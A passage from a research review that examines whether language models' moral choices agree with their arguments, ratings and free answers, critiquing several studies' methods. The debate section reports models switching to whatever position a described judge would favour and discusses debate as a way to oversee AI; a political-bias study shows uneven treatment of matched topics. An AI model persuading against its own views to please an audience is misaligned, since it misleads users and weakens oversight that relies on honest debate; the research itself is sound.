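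Some of the survey questions also fit the prompt poorly. Nair and Wang quote one about how important it is for gun owners without children at home to tell visitors with children that there are guns in the house. The prompt instructs the model to start with arguments for "the action you agree with", but a question about degrees of importance does not offer two actions.

### The technician's dilemma

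Nair and Wang illustrate the mismatch with one dilemma. A computer technician finds illegal content on a client's computer and must decide whether to breach the client's privacy by reporting it. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B consistently chose not to report. This fits its choice profile, in which respect for privacy has the second-highest rating, at 40.32 (every value presumably started at 25).

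The same model's arguments, however, often began with reasons for reporting. These were that reporting could protect children and other vulnerable people who might come across the content, that it would encourage clients to behave responsibly online, that professionals have a duty to society, and that the law matters more than a client's interests. Confidentiality and the client's freedom to decide what to store came later.

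If the model followed the instruction to start with the action it agrees with, it favoured reporting when it argued and silence when it chose. This change of sides is more basic than the inversion of the order of values that Nair and Wang describe, and it is enough to move privacy towards the end of the list. A model with a single value profile could change sides like this if the dilemma is close and the wording of the prompt determines which side it takes.

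This suggests a simpler test that needs no value labels or ratings. For each dilemma, researchers could compare the action the model chooses with the action its first argument supports. If the two match in 95 percent of dilemmas, the weak correlations must come mostly from which values the model cites for the same decision, or from how the profiles are computed. If they match in only 60 percent, the model often makes different decisions in the two tasks. That would be a more serious problem for anyone who relies on forced-choice tests, because users care more about which action a model recommends than about whether it mentions courage before integrity. Nair and Wang do not report this figure, although their existing responses should be enough to calculate it. They call their analysis of the technician case anecdotal.

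They also mention quality of life, which has a choice rating of only 26.26 but an average position of 0.05 in the arguments. In a list of ten arguments, the earliest possible position is 0.1. An average of 0.05 is possible if the lists had twenty arguments and quality of life always came first, or if the count started at zero instead of one. A value with such an extreme average probably appeared in very few responses, and we'd also expect a rating close to 25 for a value that rarely featured in the choices. The example may therefore show how noisy the scores of rare values are.

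### How much of the gap is noise?

The correction for attenuation, introduced earlier, estimates how strongly the two profiles would correlate without noise. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B has an observed correlation of about 0.23, and its argument profile has a reliability of about 0.5. If its choice profile were perfectly reliable, the corrected correlation would be

0.23 / √(0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33

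If the choice profile had a reliability of only 0.5, it would be

0.23 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.46

The next table shows the same calculation for the other instruction-tuned models. The last column gives the choice reliability at which the corrected correlation would reach 1, which would mean that noise alone could explain the whole gap.

| Instruction-tuned model | Observed | Corrected, choices perfectly reliable | Corrected, choice reliability 0.5 | Choice reliability at which noise explains everything |
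|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

For the three small models, noise could explain the whole gap only if their choice profiles were almost entirely random. Qwen2 72B's profile would not need to be nearly as random, and a correlation of 0.61 or 0.86 would mean that its choices and arguments have a good deal in common.

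Nair and Wang do not report whether the models make the same choices when asked again. The nearest evidence comes from Chiu and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 Turbo the same 100 dilemmas five times. It chose Action 1 in 45.6 dilemmas on average, with a standard deviation of 1.02. If it had tossed a coin for every dilemma, the standard deviation would have been about 5. Two runs could reach the same total with different choices, but a standard deviation of 1 implies that they typically differ on only about two dilemmas in 100, provided that the random variation in each dilemma is independent of that in the others. Five runs give only a rough estimate, and it may not apply to the models in the table, because GPT-4 Turbo is stronger and Chiu and colleagues used a setting that suppresses random variation.

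The column for perfectly reliable choices is therefore the better guide to what random variation can explain. The corrected correlations in that column run from 0.20 to 0.61, so noise explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Correcting for errors in the dilemmas and labels, which repeated prompts do not reveal, would raise them further by an unknown amount.

The correction also assumes that all the correlations are of the same kind. The correlations between choices and arguments are Pearson correlations, which use the scores in the profiles. Nair and Wang describe those for repeated arguments as Spearman correlations, which use only the ranks, although one of their table headings labels them Pearson. The two kinds usually give similar results, but they can differ when a few values have extreme scores, as rare values do here.

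The correction also assumes that the argument profiles Nair and Wang compared with the choices were as noisy as single sets of arguments written at a temperature of 0.9, which are what the reliabilities describe. The profiles may have been less noisy, which would make the correction too large. Two profiles with a reliability of 0.5 each should not correlate at much more than 0.5, yet the scale of the chart comparing list lengths goes up to 0.8. Perhaps Nair and Wang used a lower temperature for that comparison or averaged several samples. If they did the same when comparing arguments with choices, noise explains less of the gap than the table suggests.

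### What the design could hide or exaggerate

Probably the most serious flaw in the comparison is that the two profiles get their value labels from different places. To label the choices, Chiu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a story of about 80 words on what could go wrong after each action, list the people affected, and name the values at stake for each. In one dilemma, a guest must decide whether to eat a dish they dislike at a friend's house. Chiu and colleagues link eating it to care, because the friend took care in preparing the meal, and refusing it to the guest's honesty. A model that chose to eat the dish just to be polite would still get a higher rating for care.

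GPT-4o, by contrast, labels what the model wrote. An argument about not hurting the friend's feelings might also be labelled "care", but here the label would mean the guest's concern for the friend. If the same word means different things in the two profiles, they will differ even when one set of preferences produced both. Researchers could avoid this problem by labelling the model's own arguments for each action and computing the choice profile from those labels instead of the original ones.

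Nair and Wang repeated the forced choices with each action's values listed in the prompt and counted how many decisions stayed the same. Consistency was generally higher after instruction tuning, though not in Llama 3 8B, and it was higher in larger models. If naming the values changes a decision, the model probably weighed them differently before, so its original choice is weak evidence of whether it prefers those values.

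GPT-4o's labels also miss some of the values in the arguments (precision was 0.944 and recall 0.7285). The limit of five values per argument may explain some of the missing labels. If GPT-4o always chose five values and about 4.7 of them were relevant, a recall of 0.73 implies that a typical argument had six or seven relevant values, more than the limit allowed. The missing labels could systematically distort the argument profile if GPT-4o tends to pick the same prominent values and pass over others. Nair and Wang (2026) state in *Responsible NLP Checklist* that they did the human annotation themselves, so the check has no independent judges.

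The prompt for the arguments also complicates the comparison. It instructs the model to order them by its "own value preferences", which makes the result partly a self-report, and the earlier comparison of stated and revealed preferences showed that models' reports about their values can differ sharply from what their choices imply. Arguments written without this instruction might match the model's choices more closely, or less. The prompt also instructs the model to begin with the values that are "most appropriate for the given situation". In the technician's dilemma, professional duty may come first because it is the most relevant value there, even if the model doesn't generally rank it above privacy. The argument profile therefore reflects both how relevant a value is to the dilemma and how important it is to the model.

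Nair and Wang do not mention reversing the order of the two actions in the forced-choice prompt, so a tendency to answer "Action 1" could also hide a shared profile, especially in small models.

The rule that arguments for the favoured action come first could also make the agreement look stronger than it is. So could the lack of a baseline for priorities that most models share. Gemma's choices might correlate with Llama's arguments almost as well as with Gemma's own, but Nair and Wang do not report correlations between one model's choices and another's arguments. Without them, even the correlation of 0.38 for Qwen2 72B does not show that its choices reveal anything distinctive about its arguments.

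All five families are also old by 2026 standards, and most of the tested models are small. The correlation was higher for the larger model in every comparison, so the results for the 7B to 9B models probably understate the agreement in current models. Repeating the study on a recent model would show whether agreement is higher, provided that the researchers also measure the reliability of the choices and use the same labels for both profiles.

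## Do models argue differently for values they prefer?

A model's choices are a poor guide to the order of its arguments, but its preferences could still affect how it writes each one. It might argue in more detail for a value it favours, or apply that value to more kinds of situation. Nair and Wang checked the arguments they had already collected and found that those for preferred values were slightly less specific and somewhat more varied. In a separate experiment, models debated for and against their own positions, and their arguments for the disfavoured side were also more elaborate.

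### Measuring specificity and diversity

To measure specificity, Nair and Wang treat each argument as a tree. The root is the most general claim, and each branch leads from a claim to a more specific statement that supports it. The argument's specificity is the length of the longest path from the root. Suppose a model argues that friends owe each other honesty, adds that Emma's friends would feel deceived if they learned of her illness later, and supports this by describing a friend who would have flown home to see her. Each statement supports the one before it, so the path has three levels. Three unconnected reasons for honesty would make a shallower tree, even in a text of the same length.

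GPT-4o scores each argument's specificity from 1 to 5. As a check, one of the researchers scored 200 arguments by hand. The main text reports a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of scores, but the appendix gives 0.7285. The appendix also gives 0.7285 for a separate check of GPT-4o's value labels, so one of those two entries may be a copying error. With either correlation, the specificity scores would be usable but noisy.

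Nair and Wang measure diversity across all the arguments that invoke a value. They compress these arguments with gzip, a standard program that replaces repeated strings of text with short references to an earlier occurrence, and divide the original length by the compressed length. If the arguments for honesty take up 60,000 characters and gzip reduces them to 20,000, the compression ratio is 3. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity.

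### The correlations

Nair and Wang correlate both measures with the preferences they infer from the models' choices in dilemmas. On DailyDilemmas, the correlations with specificity are nearly all negative, and the strongest is about −0.17 for lists of ten arguments. The correlations with the compression ratio are also negative and reach about −0.25, so arguments for preferred values tend to be more varied. The table shows how many of the ten models have a statistically significant correlation.

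| Arguments about | Measure | Lists of 5 | Lists of 10 | Lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDilemmas | Specificity | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| DailyDilemmas | Compression ratio | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| OpinionQA | Specificity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpinionQA | Compression ratio | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The result for diversity is more robust than the result for specificity. On DailyDilemmas, the only exceptions are apparently the two versions of OLMo, whose argument profiles were unstable anyway. The result for specificity weakens as the lists get longer. This is odd, because twenty arguments provide more text per value than five and should make a real effect easier to detect. Perhaps models write shorter arguments when they must produce twenty, which would leave less room for specificity to vary.

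The OpinionQA rows are a useful test because they compare preferences from DailyDilemmas choices with arguments about other subjects, such as crime and automation. Specificity fails this test completely. Diversity partly passes, with 14 of 30 correlations significant where chance alone would produce one or two. Nair and Wang attribute the weaker results to the change of subject, but the number of values probably also matters. Arguments about only 63 questions contain fewer of the 301 values, and a correlation across fewer values has to be larger to reach significance. Nair and Wang still describe the diversity result as statistically significant "across all settings", although their charts mark 22 of the 60 correlations as not significant.

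Instruction tuning has no consistent effect on these correlations, even though it changes how specific the arguments are. After tuning, Qwen2 and OLMo write more specific arguments for most values in both datasets. Llama 3's and Mistral's arguments become more specific on OpinionQA but less specific on DailyDilemmas.

Gzip detects only repeated strings, so two arguments that make the same point in different words count as diverse. Nair and Wang therefore also computed a homogenization score, the average similarity between pairs of arguments for the same value. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares a language model's internal representations of the words and can detect paraphrases. Comparing every pair is slow, so they used 50 dilemmas instead of 300 and recomputed the compression ratios for the same 50. The table shows how each measure correlates with preferences inferred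 from choices.

| Model | Compression ratio | Homogenization score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | −0.242 | −0.254 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.189 | −0.149 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.089 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.171 | −0.182 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | −0.311 | −0.354 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruction-tuned | −0.204 | −0.150 |

A high score means similar arguments on both measures, so the negative numbers again mean that models argue in more varied ways for values they prefer. The two columns agree closely except for the base version of Gemma 2, which shows little relationship on either measure. Repeated phrases alone therefore don't explain the effect.

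### Preferred values or common values?

A simpler explanation for the diversity result is that some values apply to more dilemmas than others. If a value comes up only in a dilemma about cheating in an exam, all the arguments for it will mention students, teachers and grades. Respect can come up in dilemmas about meals, computers and funerals, so the arguments for it will differ in wording and meaning whether or not the model prefers respect. Using BERTScore does not rule out this explanation, because arguments about the same exam also resemble each other in meaning.

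For this to produce the correlation, common values would also need higher ratings. That is plausible because TrueSkill leaves a rare value close to its starting rating of 25 and can move a common one much further, and the common values may be mostly those behind the actions that models usually choose. Nair and Wang come close to this explanation. They note that a value that appears in many scenarios tends to have more diverse arguments, and they suggest that the correlation is stronger for short lists because those lists leave out less preferred values.

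The amount of text has a separate effect, probably in the opposite direction. With more text, gzip has more earlier material to match, so common values should have higher compression ratios and look less diverse. The net bias is therefore hard to guess. It would be better to draw the same number of arguments for every value, each from a different dilemma, and recompute the correlation.

Controlling for frequency in this way could also remove part of a real effect, since a model that favours honesty may bring it up in dilemmas where another model would not. To separate the effects of preference and frequency, researchers could compare different models on the same value. All ten models wrote about the same dilemmas, so honesty was equally relevant for each. If Llama 3 prefers honesty more strongly than Gemma 2 does, its arguments for honesty should be more varied. Nair and Wang already have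 the data for this comparison.

### Why disfavoured values might get more specific arguments

Nair and Wang offer two explanations for the specificity result, each with an example from the dilemma about a friend who eats your food without asking. One is that a model adds counterarguments when it presents a value it does not favour. In Qwen2 7B's choices, respect rates 32.31 and trust 29.05, but avoidance of conflict only 20.28. When this model mentions the case for avoiding a confrontation, it then objects that such approaches are "not fully aligned with the values of respect, trust, and growth". Nair and Wang think this objection raises the argument's specificity score.

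Nair and Wang's prompt defines each link in the tree as one statement supporting another. An objection does not support the claim it objects to, so if GPT-4o counts it anyway, the higher score is an error. The passage is also hardly an argument for avoiding conflict, since it ends by rejecting the idea. GPT-4o's label records that the value is present, but Nair and Wang treat the passage as support for it.

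The paper's other explanation is that a model must do more to make a disfavoured value persuasive. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B argues for open communication (32.43) by saying that healthy friendships thrive on it. Its argument for avoiding conflict (21.84) and compromise (19.33) includes practical suggestions, such as asking the friend to bring snacks or help with chores. But compromise is hard to write about without naming a concrete concession, while a general statement about communication sounds complete. The difference may come from the values themselves, not from Gemma 2's preference between them.

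GPT-4o both assigns the values and scores specificity, which makes it harder to tell whether preferences affect specificity. If it tends to label vague arguments with broad values such as respect and trust, those values will have low specificity scores, and both have high ratings in the Qwen2 example. The check against human scores does not rule this out, because it tests the specificity scores overall, not whether their errors differ between values. Comparing different models on the same value would help here too. For now, the evidence that preferences affect specificity is weak.

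### Debating for and against one's own position

A debate lets researchers compare a model's arguments for a position with its arguments against it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They were interested in debate as a way for people to supervise capable AI systems. This method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

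Carro and colleagues asked each model 300 questions without a correct answer, 200 of them from MoralChoice. The model had to take a clear stance in at most 50 words, and they treated its most frequent answer in five attempts as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. A belief in this study is therefore a stable position on one question, not a profile of value preferences.

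Two models then debated each question over three rounds, with about 200 words per turn. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, judged which position was right. In the main version, the debaters wrote simultaneously, both models argued both sides, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings. One covered debates in which the model defended its own position, and the other covered debates in which it argued against that position. All four models had higher ratings when defending their own positions. The same was true when a single model tried to convince a judge that asked questions.

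The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have agreed with the positions the models favour, so winning more often on those positions does not show that the models argue for them more convincingly. On a typical question, it chose the same position in 84.5 percent of the 24 judgements, no matter which model was defending it, compared with an average of about 58 percent for a judge who tossed a coin. The four models also seem to agree with each other on most of the questions, many of which have an answer that few people would dispute, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shares their position on a question and picks it 84.5 percent of the time, every model will win 84.5 percent of its debates on its own side and 15.5 percent on the other, even if it argues equally well for both. Having both models argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it does not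 remove the advantage of defending the position the judge prefers.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. They could separate the judge's opinion from the quality of the arguments by using the questions on which the debaters disagree. On those questions, one model defends a position it holds, and another defends the same position but doesn't hold it. If the model that holds the position wins more often, the judge's opinion cannot be the reason.

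Other research also gives reason for caution about AI judges. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that a weaker model may stick with its initial view whatever the debaters write. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgements of persuasion and whether people had changed their minds. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and to overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. An argument that persuades Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore not persuade a person.

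Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare the arguments directly. For each question and debater, it judged three pairs of arguments by the same model, each with one argument for the model's own position and one against it, without being told which was which. It more often judged the argument against the model's own position to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Arguments for a model's own position were less likely to attack the opponent, though the one percentage the paper reports for this is only about 54 percent.

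This result is harder to explain by the evaluator's opinions. If GPT-5-chat shares the debaters' usual positions, its bias should favour arguments for those positions, but it preferred arguments for the opposing side. As in Nair and Wang's result for specificity, the disfavoured side gets more supporting detail. Carro and colleagues compare the debaters to human liars, who tend to tell longer and more elaborate stories because lying is demanding, but they doubt that this carries over to AI systems.

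A more ordinary explanation is that the disfavoured side is often harder to defend. Arguing for taking a bribe takes examples and special circumstances, while the case against it is obvious. The debaters' prompts could also have contributed, because they described a judge whose character Carro and colleagues had designed to conflict with the model's position. The real judge was given no such character, but a model arguing against its own position may still have been writing for a judge that the prompt suggested would agree.

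When Carro and colleagues gave a model one of these descriptions of the judge and let it choose which side to defend, it often abandoned its own position for the one the judge would presumably like. It rarely did so without a description. A developer who knows a model's usual position therefore can't assume that the model will defend that position when prompted to persuade someone.

### Matched political topics

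Political topics allow a more careful match between the two sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) gave models the same request about counterparts on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. When asked to criticize two religions, for example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms.

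An AI judge compared each pair of responses on 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats and uneven scrutiny, and scored the pair on a three-point scale. On the resulting measure, 100 percent means no detectable asymmetry. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4 percent, the highest of the existing models.

Earlier models did much better on a test by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states the aim of treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4. The models and scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison with the results of Phan and colleagues. Scores also depend on which model acts as judge.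 According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude rated some pairs of responses as uneven in depth and evidence, while GPT-5 seemed to give those qualities less weight.

These tests show that models can argue unevenly about matched topics. But because the tests define the two sides by politics rather than by the model's own choices, they don't show whether a model prefers the side it treats better.

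### Do preferences shape the arguments?

Nair and Wang call the agreement between choices and argument order weak, yet they conclude that preferences "shape" how models argue. The correlations behind the two claims are about the same size. For the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, choices on the 50 dilemmas correlate with argument order at 0.12 to 0.24 and with the compression ratio at −0.17 to −0.20. Preferences could have a small but detectable effect on both the order and the style of arguments, while the dilemma, the prompt and the labels account for most of the variation in each.

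"Shape" also implies causation, but separate habits learned from the same training text could produce these correlations. For example, a model might argue for honesty in varied ways only because that text praised honesty in many settings.

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tested for a causal effect by writing a statement of belief into a model's prompt, with a strength from 1 to 5, and having copies of the model debate cases from professional ethics. Models argued more persuasively for a claim when the prompt said they believed it, and less persuasively when it said they believed the opposite. The experiment shows that the prompt has a causal effect, but a model told that it firmly believes a claim may treat this as an instruction to defend it. The result therefore does not show whether preferences acquired in training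 have the same effect.

Phan and colleagues found more suggestive evidence by intervening in the opposite direction. They trained Qwen3-14B to write evenly and helpfully about opposing political topics, using roughly 500 prompts for each goal. Its score for rhetorical symmetry rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent. They then gave it forced choices between outcomes that affected different groups of people, and used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to estimate how much it valued lives in each group. The training had rewarded only the model's writing, but its valuations also became more equal for all four kinds of group they tested: race, religion, political orientation and public figures. The distance from equal valuation fell by 24 to 67 percent.

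A shared cause of choices and arguments would produce this kind of transfer, but so would a general habit of treating groups alike, which the model could have learned in training and applied separately in each task. Phan and colleagues also studied how the model treats groups, not how it ranks values such as honesty and privacy. To test Nair and Wang's claim more closely, researchers could train a model to make different choices about one value, without rewarding any change in its writing. They could then check whether its arguments for that value become more varied while its arguments for other values stay the same.

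## Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

Nair and Wang compared choices with lists of arguments that models wrote on request. In STONIC, a preprint from August 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues compared choices with ratings and with short free answers, which look more like the advice a user would get. Models usually chose the option they had rated higher. The values in their free answers matched their choices less closely, though the size of the match depends a great deal on which value scorer is used.

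### Four tasks for each situation

Chetvergov and colleagues used 5,144 situations from AIRiskDilemmas, DailyDilemmas, MoralChoice and Value Portrait. Value Portrait has five possible responses to each situation, and the other datasets have two. They gave each model four tasks for each situation.

| Task | What the model sees | What it must return |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | one option at a time | one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" |
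| Choice | two options, in both orders | the one closer to what it would do or endorse |
| Free answer | the situation only | a concise answer saying what to do and why |
| Own-answer choice | its free answer and one option, in both orders | the one closer to what it would do or endorse |

The study covers 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. Twenty are instruction-tuned and 15 are base models. They include Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which Nair and Wang also tested, and newer models such as Qwen3.6 27B. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature zero, so we don't know how much its free answers would vary if it wrote them again.

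Chetvergov and colleagues decided in advance when to count an effect as supported. In each of the four datasets, at least 80 percent of the answers must be usable, and the usable answers must cover at least 80 situations. The effect must have the same direction in at least three datasets, and leaving out any one dataset must not reverse it. All datasets have equal weight, so the 3,000 AI dilemmas don't outweigh the 104 situations from Value Portrait.

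The effect must also remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. If none of the 35 configurations had a real effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would still produce one or two false positives on average. The Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/35, the next smallest below 0.05/34, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5 percent.

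Many models gave too few usable answers for some of the tests. Nearly all the base models failed to return ratings in the required words, so only one of the 17 models with enough data to compare ratings and choices is a base model. STONIC therefore can't show whether instruction tuning brings ratings and choices closer together. In the 13 model families where it can compare free answers, tuning hardly changed the values. Each value's score typically moved by no more than 0.03, and the average scores for the ten values range from 0 to 0.15.

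### Ratings and choices

For each pair of options, a model scores 1 if it chose the option it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other and 0.5 if the ratings tied. Random choices would average 0.5. Ten of the 17 models passed all the rules, with a median score of 0.728. The other seven fell short only because they gave too few usable answers. All 17 scored above 0.5 in every dataset. The scores ranged from 0.58 for the base version of Granite 3.3 8B, an IBM model, to 0.86 for Qwen3.6 27B.

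These figures probably understate the agreement, because when a model rates two options equally, choosing either one counts as half a match. If ratings tied in 30 percent of pairs, a score of 0.728 would mean that the model followed its ratings in about 83 percent of the remaining pairs. Agreement was weaker on Value Portrait (a median of 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 elsewhere), perhaps because several of its five responses are often reasonable.

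This test does not require value labels. Its results are good evidence that a model's preferences between actions carry over from one short format to another, which counts against the strongest version of the format hypothesis. They do not show which values underlie those preferences.

### Option order

All 18 models with enough data favoured one position by a statistically significant margin. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. Because these leans run in opposite directions, the median across models is only two percentage points towards the first option, which understates the effect. Ignoring direction, the typical lean is about 7 points, and the largest is 16, for Ministral 8B.

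When a model picks the same option in both orders, it chooses each position once. Ministral 8B chose the first position 65.7 percent of the time, so it must have chosen the first position in both orders for at least 31 percent of the pairs. Order may have decided more pairs than that, because any pairs in which the model chose the second position both times would partly cancel its lean toward the first.

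The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B chose the second option about 61 percent of the time. Nair and Wang always listed acting first and not acting second, so this tendency may have distorted Llama's choice profile in their study. It may also have contributed to Llama's choice not to report the illegal content in the technician's dilemma, although the two studies word their prompts differently.

Other experiments have found much larger order effects. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed a study in which five models, all released by 2024, chose between two descriptions of a product, paper or film. Where the records include positions, order decided between 8 and 84 percent of the choices, with a median of 40 percent. *GYROval* (2026) cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that models' answers to survey questions are close to random after a correction for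 order and labels. The choices in STONIC are not random, since they agree with the ratings even though every pair appeared in both orders.

### Comparing the values

Chetvergov and colleagues scored every option and every free answer on Schwartz's ten values with ValueLlama, the scorer from Ye and colleagues. The choice profile adds the scores of each chosen option and subtracts those of the rejected one. The rating profile gives an option more weight the further the model rated it above the others for the same situation. The free-answer profile uses the scores of the model's own text.

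| Profiles compared | Models | Median rank correlation | Range | Same-situation similarity above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Choice and free answer | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 | 0.074 |
| Rating and free answer | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 | 0.070 |

The last column compares sets of scores within each situation and gives the median cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets have the same pattern and −1 when they have opposite patterns. The baseline pairs each set with one from a randomly chosen situation in the same dataset. A model that mentions security everywhere would look consistent even in these random pairs, so subtracting the baseline removes the effect of such general habits. The difference shows whether, for example, the model's answer about Emma's illness reflects the values it favoured when choosing for Emma.

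The close match between ratings and choices mostly repeats the behavioural result. With two options, both profiles use the same difference between the options' scores, so for any one situation their patterns must be either the same or exactly opposite. If ValueLlama wrongly scores an option as supporting power, that error also enters both profiles. A free answer is new text with new scoring errors, so we should expect it to match less well even if the model's preferences are the same in all three tasks.

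The way the profiles are built may also make the figures of about 0.07 too low. Suppose both of Emma's options express care for her friends, one by telling them and the other by sparing them. Subtracting one option's scores from the other's then removes benevolence from the choice profile. A free answer that recommends telling them might still express strong benevolence, so the two profiles would differ even though the model favoured the same action both times. A fairer test would check which option each free answer recommends.

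To count as having a shared profile, a model needed scores for at least 80 percent of its free answers. No model could pass, however consistent it was, because ValueLlama gave 47 percent of the free answers no score on any value, and even the model with the best coverage had only 78 percent of its answers scored. The results therefore do not show whether ratings, choices and free answers share one profile.

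All 23 correlations between choices and free answers are positive, which is unlikely to be chance even though the models have overlapping training data. But they may be positive simply because the models share the same priorities. If we rank the ten values by their average scores across models, the ranking from choices correlates with the ranking from free answers at 0.58, slightly more than the 0.50 for a typical model on its own. Averaging reduces noise, which favors the first figure, but the comparison still gives no reason to think that a model's own choices predict its free answers better than other models' choices would.

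The average profiles also rank some values differently. Self-direction ranks first in choices but fifth in free answers. ValueLlama finds it in 28 percent of the free answers, more often than any other value, but those answers support it much less consistently than they support benevolence (0.30 compared with 0.89, where 1 is full support). When models write freely, they apparently often mention a person's independence to qualify it. Achievement rises from ninth in choices to fourth in free answers.

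The situations affect the free-answer profile too. Security ranks first in the free answers to AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice, conformity in those to DailyDilemmas, and benevolence in those to Value Portrait. Chetvergov and colleagues also gave the models a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values, which shares no situations with the free answers. For the 14 models with usable data, the median correlation between the questionnaire and free-answer profiles was 0.04. Universalism ranked second in the questionnaire and ninth in the free answers.

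### One situation in detail

Chetvergov and colleagues illustrate these differences with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model from Z.ai. In one Value Portrait situation, apparently about a divorce, the model gave its highest average rating, 4.5 out of 6, to a response recommending personal growth and a support network. When the model compared the responses in pairs, it chose a different response all eight times that response was an option (against each of four others, in both orders). In its free answer, the model recommended a divorce attorney, a plan and resources to "regain control".

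These answers are compatible, since somebody could endorse all three pieces of advice and a free answer can go beyond the options. But the model's top values also differ across the three formats overall. The top two are stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers. For Qwen3.6 27B, by contrast, conformity and self-direction are the top two in both ratings and choices, and conformity is still second in the free answers.

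GLM-4.7-Flash is not the best example. Only 53 percent of its choices were usable, so some of the shift in its profiles could come from which situations dropped out.

### Five readings of the same free answers

Chetvergov and colleagues used five scorers on the free answers. Two of the scorers use the same extracted statements and differ only in how they score them.

| Scorer | Records support or opposition | Answers with any score | Answers with several values | Leading values |
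|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | yes | 53% | 26% | benevolence, security, conformity |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | no | 96% | 0.3% | universalism, security, conformity |
| DeBERTa, each sentence | no | 97% | 1% | security, conformity, benevolence |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | no | 97% | 13% | security, conformity, benevolence |
| FULCRA | yes | 97% | 96% | benevolence, security, self-direction |

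From the same extracted statements, DeBERTa ranks universalism first and ValueLlama ranks it ninth. ValueLlama ranks it low because it detects universalism in fewer than 5 percent of answers, though it scores those answers as almost fully supportive. For example, DeBERTa often labels answers about environmental responsibility as universalism, while ValueLlama gives them no score. The disagreement is reversed for achievement, which ValueLlama ranks fourth and all three versions of DeBERTa rank in the bottom two. The rise of achievement in free answers may therefore reflect ValueLlama's scoring more than the models' values.

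ValueLlama and the sentence-by-sentence DeBERTa give the same leading value for only 31 percent of individual answers. The rating and choice profiles depend on scores for the datasets' options, which also differ between scorers. Across the 10,600 option texts, the scores from ValueLlama, FULCRA and DeBERTa (with extracted statements) correlate at only 0.11 to 0.14.

Chetvergov and colleagues had three people label 200 free answers, 50 from each dataset, to see which scorer was closest to human judgement. The annotators marked each of the ten values as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction. They agreed only moderately on which values were present (a kappa of 0.415, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A value counted as present if at least two annotators found it.

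A good scorer should give a value that the annotators found in an answer a higher score than one they did not find. Guessing would get this right half the time. FULCRA got it right 89 percent of the time, DeBERTa with extracted statements 78 percent and ValueLlama 59 percent. FULCRA's figure covers only 91 of the answers, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

The main profiles in STONIC thus come from ValueLlama, the scorer that did worst in this check. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that ValueLlama was trained to judge relevance and direction, not to list every value in a text. But a value that it misses adds nothing to the profile. They also found an explicit statement about a value in each of eight answers that ValueLlama left unscored and DeBERTa scored strongly. Random errors would make the agreement between choices and free answers look weaker than it is. Systematic errors,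 such as missing most expressions of universalism, could make it look weaker or stronger.

Chetvergov and colleagues also ranked 17 models by consistency, and the ranking hardly changed with the scorer (the correlations were at least 0.966). This doesn't establish that the choice of scorer matters little, because every model's score includes the agreement between its ratings and choices, which is the same for every scorer.

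### Ten broad values or 301 narrow ones

The correlation of 0.50 between choices and free answers looks much better than 0.38, the highest correlation that Nair and Wang found over 301 values. The length of the list of values could explain much of this difference.

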